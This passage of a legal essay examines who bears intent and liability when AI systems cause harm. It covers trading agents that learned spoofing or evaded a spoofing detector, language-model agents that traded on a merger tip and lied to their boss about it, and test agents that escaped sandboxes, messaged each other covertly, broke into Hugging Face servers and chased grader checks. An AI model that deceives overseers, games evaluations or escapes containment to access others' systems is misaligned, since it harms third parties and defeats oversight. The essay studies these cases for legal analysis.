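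If a system learns the same pattern, prosecutors still have the trading records but lose the rest of this evidence. Nobody asked for a decoy or wrote a cancellation rule, and an engineer could truthfully testify that the only instruction was to make money. The fill rates would still show what the system does but, as with learned hiring and lending models, they would be weak evidence of anyone's purpose.

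Prosecutors would have a better case if a compliance officer had shown managers the fill rates and the managers had left the system running, because they would then know that the system would cancel almost every new large order. Prosecutors could argue that placing orders with that knowledge amounts to intending to cancel them. The managers could reply, as in *Feeney*, that knowing about a result is different from seeking it. The Seventh Circuit did not need to settle this, because Coscia's instructions showed what he wanted.

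Evidence against a trader may not be enough against the developer of the trader's software. Jitesh Thakkar's firm built a tool that another trader, Navinder Sarao, used for spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

### Trading agents that learned to manipulate

Simulations have shown that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to manipulate a market. Byrd built a simulated stock market with about 1,000 automated traders. Ten of them tried to predict short-term price moves from other traders' orders, which made them easy to mislead. Byrd then added a Q-learning agent, the type of algorithm used in many of the pricing experiments, and rewarded it for trading profits minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

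One version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made about $400 a day and did not spoof. A second version could also place buy orders slightly below the market price and cancel them. It made about $62,000 a day, mainly at the expense of the ten traders who watched the order book. A detector that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing gave this version an average score of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for a spoofing strategy that Byrd had written by hand and 0 for an honest one.

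Byrd then trained the agent again, reducing its reward whenever the detector recognised spoofing. The score fell to 0.07 and profit to about $20,000 a day. A firm that tested its system this way could avoid most of the spoofing, but it would give up two-thirds of the profit. If it ran the test and deployed the more profitable version anyway, prosecutors would have some evidence that the firm chose to allow spoofing, which the agent's learned behaviour alone would not provide.

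Byrd's agent had only six possible actions, and Byrd had already confirmed that the agent could combine them into profitable spoofing. An earlier paper, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), modelled spoofing directly to find out what makes it attractive to traders. In a recent experiment, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), the agent had more to discover than Byrd's did, because it could trade any amount up to a limit at each of 21 steps, as long as it ended with no shares.

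In this simulated market, several small orders move the price more than one large order of the same total size. Suppose an order's effect on the price is the square root of its size. Nine separate orders to buy one share raise the price by nine units, but a single order to sell nine shares lowers it by only three. A trader can therefore push the price up with small purchases and then sell everything in one order near the top. The agent was not given a model of how orders moved prices, but it found profitable strategies that exploited this effect. It succeeded at moderate volatility but failed when prices were very volatile.

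The agent could expect a profit only by moving the price itself, though, because it had to end with no shares and prices otherwise moved at random. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes another simulation in which an evolutionary search produced a manipulation strategy that nobody had coded.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several such studies and concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". It also cites a model that learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate trading. Byrd explains that researchers had trained this model against a detector, so evading detection was part of its task. None of these studies measures how often deployed systems learn to spoof on real exchanges.

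### Agents that traded on a tip

Language models have also broken trading rules in simulations without being told to. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform, then gave it a confidential tip about a merger. The model often traded on the tip and hid the reason from its fictional boss.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test with seven open-weight models. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2%. In each team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a trade and one decided. Under the strongest pressure, which the researchers call existential, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs. When the boss asked directly whether the agent had known about the merger, single agents kept up the deception in 31% of all runs and teams in 62%.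 The models, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

If a human trader lied like this, prosecutors would treat the lie as evidence of guilt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the inference is weaker for a model. A system that tossed one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and conceal the fact a quarter of the time, although nothing in it aimed to mislead anyone. Language models are far less random, but Shkolnikov notes that the GPT-4 experiment supplied the role and the pressure, and that changing the instructions substantially changed how often the model traded.

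The lie could even help the deployer, because a manager who had read only the agent's false report would not know about the tip, and it would be harder to prove that the manager intended anything unlawful. EU law is stricter. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an insider who trades while holding inside information can be presumed to have used it, unless the insider shows otherwise. If a court attributed the agent's information to the firm, the firm's records would show that it had received the tip before it traded.

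### Bitcoin at 250 times the market rate

Contract law faces a similar difficulty when two programs make a deal that no person is watching. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied about 98% of its market-making trades, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped making new offers to exchange the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin.

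By 19 April few offers were left. The exchange's software used those offers to value customers' positions, and it wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay. It then automatically began buying ether for them at the best available price.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's rules that made completed orders irreversible.

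Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. A bad bargain normally binds, but Singapore law makes an exception when one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. The common law requires actual knowledge, but under equity, a more flexible body of rules, it is enough that the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

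Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output) and could not develop responses of its own, so its behaviour could be traced to Boonen's choices. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They also counted anything that Boonen or others running the software learned before the trades took place, because otherwise a firm could notice a fault on an exchange and leave its program running to profit from it.

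Boonen passed this test. He had included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had reduced it from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered customers with borrowed ether. The majority added that, in any case, the customers had not been mistaken about a contract term. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. B2C2 won its contract claim, but the court rejected a separate claim for breach of trust.

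Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented and would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He found the answer obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered the email irrelevant because Boonen sent it after the contracts existed.

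The majority was strict for a practical reason: traders who use such programs agree to be bound without a final look at each deal, and need to know that completed trades will stand. B2C2's software might have resold the bitcoin within seconds. Mance accepted this concern and would have reversed the trades only because no outside buyer was affected. His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate, but much harder to apply to one that is 50% too high.

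### When nobody chose the price

The majority's approach works because Boonen chose the number 10 and could explain why. Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on trading data, and the model had learned to quote extreme prices whenever few offers remained, because trapped buyers sometimes accept them. This pricing would be more exploitative than Boonen's fallback. But nobody would have designed the model to exploit a mistake, so Quoine would probably still lose.

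The reasoning in *Quoine* depended on a person having chosen the software's response, which determinism alone does not establish. A trained model with fixed weights and no random choices also gives the same output every time for the same input, yet nobody may know why it quotes a particular price. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

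Two ideas from the case would transfer more easily to learned systems. The majority's rule about later knowledge would apply to a firm whose staff saw the model charging absurd prices and let it continue. Mance's test is objective. It compares the trade with the market, so it does not depend on a programmer's state of mind, but it would catch only obvious errors.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

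First, the judge held that a reasonable person in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts", according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be wrong.

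The second was fault. American law generally requires a private person to prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters counted as a public figure but had not shown even negligence. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says there was no evidence that the company knew of or recklessly disregarded the risk that this user would receive a false answer. The firm also pointed to OpenAI's work on reducing errors and its warnings to users.

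So it was not enough that ChatGPT was known to invent things. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court refused to make a developer automatically liable for every invented statement. He also reads the ruling as implying that any effort to reduce such errors rules out actual malice. Such a rule would go too far, since a company can reduce errors in general while knowing that its chatbot keeps repeating a particular false statement.

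The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. The journalist had quickly found out that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

English law starts from a much stricter rule. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a humorous story about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, whom it said it had invented. A real barrister of that name sued and won because readers could reasonably think the story was about him, whatever the newspaper had intended. Today's claimants must also show serious harm, and some intermediaries have defences, but a claim over a false statement that nobody chose to make is still much easier to fit within English law than American law.

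### Does telling the company make a difference?

Walters did not ask OpenAI for a correction before suing, but Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, complained to Meta before he sued it in 2025. He alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and that it kept making false claims about him for months after he told the company. Meta settled that August, so no court decided whether his warnings were enough to prove actual malice.

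American courts judge malice at the time of publication, so a newspaper's later refusal to retract a story does not by itself prove malice. But a chatbot can repeat the same falsehood to a new user, and each answer could count as a new publication. If the company has by then received convincing evidence that the claim is false, it can no longer say it knew only that its chatbot makes errors in general.

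The company could still argue that it tried to stop the repetition. There may be no single line that an engineer can delete to remove a false claim, and the model may word the claim differently next time. Engineers can block a name, but that also stops the chatbot from saying anything true about that person, or about anyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT cut off answers containing certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false claims.

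Private claimants may not need to prove knowledge. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, saying it had lost customers because Google's AI-written search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, negligence could be enough. Notice would then help show what a careful company would have corrected. In other legal systems, courts may be able to order a defendant to stop without finding fault. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg provisionally ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded.

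### What can replace proof of purpose

American defamation law accepts knowledge in place of purpose most readily, even when the plaintiff is a public figure. A specific warning can therefore turn a weak claim into a strong one. Under the *Quoine* majority's approach to contract law, knowledge helps only if the firm acquires it before the trade. The American spoofing ban is the most demanding of these rules because it requires intent to cancel. Design documents like Coscia's can prove that intent, but an ignored warning may prove only recklessness, which the CFTC says is insufficient. A regulator can impose a fine under the EU's market abuse rules without any of this evidence.

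Warnings to users can also protect a company, as ChatGPT's warnings to the journalist helped OpenAI. Where liability depends on knowledge, a firm therefore has a reason to publish disclaimers and, like the lender, a reason not to check what its model has learned. But a complaint from an injured person makes ignorance harder to claim, so a warning to OpenAI about Walters could have hurt the company.

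## Who answers when an AI agent breaks into a computer nobody told it to attack?

American and British computer crime laws mainly punish people who meant to get into a computer without permission. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says that a person who did the same would probably have broken American law.

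### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, in sealed environments with no internet access. OpenAI had also applied fewer safeguards than it does to its public products. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

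Agents that were stuck found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. The agents looked for solutions on outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other services. Inside OpenAI's own network, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

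Much of this did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the hidden answer, but they had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version made no such check.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had done it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened its testing environments.

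OpenAI also found part of the likely cause in its own training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in July, in which case the attack came partly from a goal learned in training.

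### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. They did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

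In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

When the three models involved saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest kept attacking, the second concluded that it was in a simulation after all, and the newest stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because its models used a connection that people had left open, while OpenAI's broke out.

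That difference could affect how careful each company appears. It matters less under computer crime statutes, which depend on what a person intended. Staff at both companies wanted the models to carry out attacks, but only on targets the staff had permission to attack.

### Intentional access

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information by doing so. Britain's equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The main offences in both statutes require proof of the person's mental state in the initial act, but several require less proof of what the person thought about the resulting harm.

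| Offence | Mental state for the access or act | Mental state for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intentional access | None |
| CFAA, computer fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Part of the intent to defraud |
| CFAA, sending harmful code | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| CFAA, damage and loss | Intentional access | None |
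| UK act, section 1 | Intent to gain access, knowing it is unauthorised | None |
| UK act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intent to impair a computer or data, or recklessness about doing so |

On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove the first step. Mishcon de Reya takes the same view of section 1 of the UK act. The firm sees a possible gap in the law, because it is unclear whether a company commits any offence by recklessly or negligently releasing a system that then hacks someone.

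Section 1 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and Anthropic's staff thought that everything within the models' reach belonged to the exercise. The section also requires intent, but that intent need not concern any particular computer. The staff might therefore meet the intent requirement, because they told the models to break into whatever machine held the hidden information.

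The US Congress deliberately left careless access out of the CFAA. In 1986 it changed the mental state required for the offence of obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who accidentally access someone else's files. A Senate committee explained that the offence was not aimed at "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The intent requirement also protects a company running hundreds of hacking agents at once, although Congress did not have that case in mind.

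### The Morris worm

People who think OpenAI could be guilty often cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program designed to spread across the early internet. He wanted to show that security was weak and meant the program to go unnoticed. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

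At the time, the statute covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and prevented others from using them, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the disruption as well as the access. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

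*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that Morris's program spread without further direction from him. The case therefore shows that a person can intentionally access computers they never individually chose. The case would help prosecutors if, for example, a firm told an agent to break into a competitor's server and the agent also disabled a hospital's. The firm could not escape liability for the first break-in by saying it never wanted to cause damage.

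But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers and was surprised only by the scale of the disruption, whereas OpenAI didn't expect the intrusion at all. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed over a software update that had damaged a car's system. Porsche didn't intend the damage, but like Morris it had acted deliberately, in its case by sending the update to the car.

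Prosecutors could reply that OpenAI told its agents to hack and was mistaken only about where they would do it. But the access was unauthorised because of where they did it. Security firms routinely attack their clients' computers with permission, which is not a crime. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that commentators generally think charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. It considers the lack of serious damage another difference from Morris's case.

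### What the earlier warnings prove

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The security team closed some gaps and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access.

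OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders handling the early July problem did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be reckless if it disables safeguards and then tests a highly capable hacking model on a network with some route to the outside world. The warnings suggest that people at OpenAI knew about the risk, which strengthens that argument. But in the CFAA offence they rely on, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the prosecution must also prove intentional access, as in *Morris*. The act defines damage as impairing data or a system, so copying files may not count as damage.

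A civil claim would face the same problem. The CFAA lets victims sue for their losses only if the defendant violated the act, so they too must prove intentional access, though to a lower standard of proof.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers wilful blindness instead. It relies mainly on *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court found wilful blindness where a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The known conduct of OpenAI's staff looks different, because they investigated the June alert but misjudged it, and one team did not know what another had seen. That may be negligent or even reckless, but to prove wilful blindness a prosecutor would need evidence that someone had avoided finding out.

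Even that evidence might not be enough, for the same reason as under *Feeney*. Wilful blindness can replace knowledge, but the main CFAA offences require intent, which the 1986 Senate committee described as a "conscious objective". An executive who knew that agents would probably escape, but hoped they would not, lacked that objective.

A jury can still treat ignored warnings as evidence of intent. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a competitor's prices, and the agent gets them by breaking into the competitor's network. If the manager sees how the agent got them and repeats the request every week, a jury could reasonably conclude that the manager wants the break-ins. OpenAI is harder to accuse of intending the attack because it gained nothing from it, and the attack made its test results less useful.

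Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a company can use a careful risk assessment to defend itself against an accusation of recklessness. The same document could also prove that the company knew about the danger, so it would help only if the company acted on it.

A June 2026 executive order directed the US Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot remove a statute's intent requirement. No prosecution over the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents was publicly known by 6 December 2026.

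### When a user sends the agent

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the access was intentional. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Perplexity let users keep sending it there, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

The dispute was at first about authorisation. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which, as Mondaq explains, allows a website to revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

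The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August without deciding whether Amazon's objection made the access unauthorised. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this is because the browser runs on the customer's own computer. It sends pictures of the page to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court regarded the assistant as a tool, not a person who could access anything in the legal sense.

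Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court limited its conclusion to "the facts presented". The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the case continues in the trial court.

The ruling could help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity. If an agent is only a tool, its access must be attributed to a person or company. No customer sent the agents to Hugging Face, and OpenAI ran both the agents and the computers they started from. A court could therefore attribute the access to OpenAI, but it would still have to find that OpenAI intended it.

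### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not rely on a computer crime statute.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state does not have to prove that a company meant to do wrong. Even for a fraudulent practice, it only has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. If OpenAI said it tested its models under strict control when it did not, the state could win without showing that anyone wanted a break-in or knew the statements were false.

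A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. A defendant's knowledge may matter in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But it is much easier to prove that a defendant knew about a danger than that it intended a particular intrusion. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" its models could behave destructively and deceptively.

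The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. Foreseeability is more familiar from negligence cases, but here it also counters the suggestion that the agents simply went rogue, which California's AB 316 would not allow as a defence anyway.

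According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. These were not necessarily all break-ins, since an agent can escape its limits without entering anyone else's computer. The complaint also alleges attacks on databases of widely used code, on informational websites and on foreign government databases holding health information.

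The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The attorney general's office opened a formal inquiry in August and later served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI allegedly responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

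The complaint and OpenAI's August report disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by the company's own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The report says that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Internal records should show which account is correct. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring detected the activity, but about a week too late to prevent the intrusion.

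### OpenAI's reply and what California wants

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, describing an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. The company says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It adds that it has cooperated constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

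OpenAI's disclosures support its claim of openness. Much of what the public knows about the warnings comes from the company, and penalising a firm heavily for what it reveals could discourage others from revealing anything. Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, and Axios reports that Meta has disclosed a similar one. But a problem common to every lab is easier to foresee. OpenAI's reply would be stronger if it could show that other labs with similar warnings had taken no more care.

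California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. According to Boone, it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

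The alleged deception could cost OpenAI far more than the intrusions, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But if the court counted misleading statements separately for each customer who saw them, a million customers could mean $2.5 billion per defendant. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting deceptive communications individually.

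The nuisance claim is less certain. The California Department of Justice argues in its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company does not interfere with a right that everyone shares. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law should extend beyond its traditional subjects. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers and overturned a $465 million judgment. California's courts have been more willing to extend it, as the lead paint case shows. No court had ruled on any of the allegations against OpenAI by 6 December 2026.

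### The EU's research exemption

The European Commission could examine the same incidents under the EU's AI Act. The act lets it ask developers of general-purpose models for information, which could include how they test and contain those models.

Developers of the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models' security and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer breached them intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that anyone intended a break-in.

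Before the Commission reaches that question, OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the act does not cover their tests, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The argument is strongest for models that no customer could use, such as OpenAI's internal research model, and weaker for any model already on sale.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that exclusion may not apply when an agent escapes a test and attacks a real company. The act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which suggests a planned trial rather than an accidental escape. The Commission has a better argument against the exemption in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which apply the duty to manage serious risks to a powerful model's whole lifecycle, starting with its main training run. Like the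 guidelines on prohibited practices, these don't bind courts, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether a test is still exempt once it has harmed someone outside the laboratory.

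## Can intent be found in the AI system and attributed to its deployer?

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, but the agents got around several obstacles to do so. Some scholars argue that in such cases courts should look for intent in the system's behaviour and attribute it to the deployer. An intent standard could then apply to harms that no person chose. A court would need evidence of the system's aim and a legal rule that attributes that aim to the deployer.

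### Intent as a legal tool

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that intent in law has never described what goes on inside a mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Criminal courts also infer purpose from conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule.

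Gervais and Nay argue that this does not make the system a legal person, because status, attribution and governance are separate questions. *Status* concerns whether a system is a person with rights, and they say it should not be. *Attribution* concerns whose conduct or intent the law should take the system's behaviour to be. *Governance* concerns how to manage the risks and pay for the harm, for example through regulation or insurance. A court can attribute a chatbot's promise to an airline without deciding the chatbot's status. It can also attribute intent for one purpose only, such as a tort claim, whereas personhood would apply in every area of law.

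They propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond its instructions
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether the deployer used it in a high-risk setting, such as finance or services for children

Only the first two factors are evidence of an aim. The other three are reasons to hold somebody responsible, and a chatbot for children whose behavior can't be explained could meet all of them without aiming at anything. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify attributing intent but do not prove that a system has intentions. This makes the test less predictable than an ordinary finding of fact, especially as they don't say how much each factor should count.

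The researchers also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it never switched to an easier goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences with only broad aims to guide them. To get better terms, the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had told them to use. The negotiations are more relevant to liability, because somebody had assigned the goal of building the web server.

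### Agents with legal duties

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They accept that we blame the stabber and not the knife. But they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

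In practice, the proposal would require the people who build and use agents to make sure the agents refuse to break important laws, even when ordered to. It is aimed especially at government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. The proposal is meant to complement the deployer's liability.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with offences that require a mental state. A court could infer an agent's mental state from outward signs, as it does with people. For example, it could presume that an agent "knows" any information someone has given it for the task. It could also read the agent's written reasoning or, if the science improves, examine the activity inside the model.

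Alternatively, a legislature could remove the mental-state requirement from the AI version of an offence. An agent would commit the AI version of a deceptive business practice if it made a false statement and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm to result. This test is objective, so it would replace the intent standard.

### Separating aims from side effects

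Persistence can show that a system is pursuing a goal, but not which of its results is the goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) gives a formal definition of intent that separates intended results from the others. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been guaranteed regardless of its action.

In simplified form, let *V*(*a*) be the score the agent expects from its chosen action *a*, and *V*(*b*) the lower score it expects from an alternative *b*. Let *V*(*b* | *O*) be the score it would expect from *b* if outcome *O* were guaranteed. The agent intended *O* if, for some alternative,

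*V*(*b* | *O*) ≥ *V*(*a*)

In the earlier example, two petrol stations each earn $200 a day, or about $190 once one cuts its price by a cent and the other matches it. Suppose one station's pricing agent tries to maximise profit over 30 days, and high fuel prices also push up local taxi fares.

| Agent's choice | As things are | If the rival's price stayed high anyway | If taxi fares rose anyway |
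|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Cut it by a cent | $5,700 | $11,400 | $5,700 |

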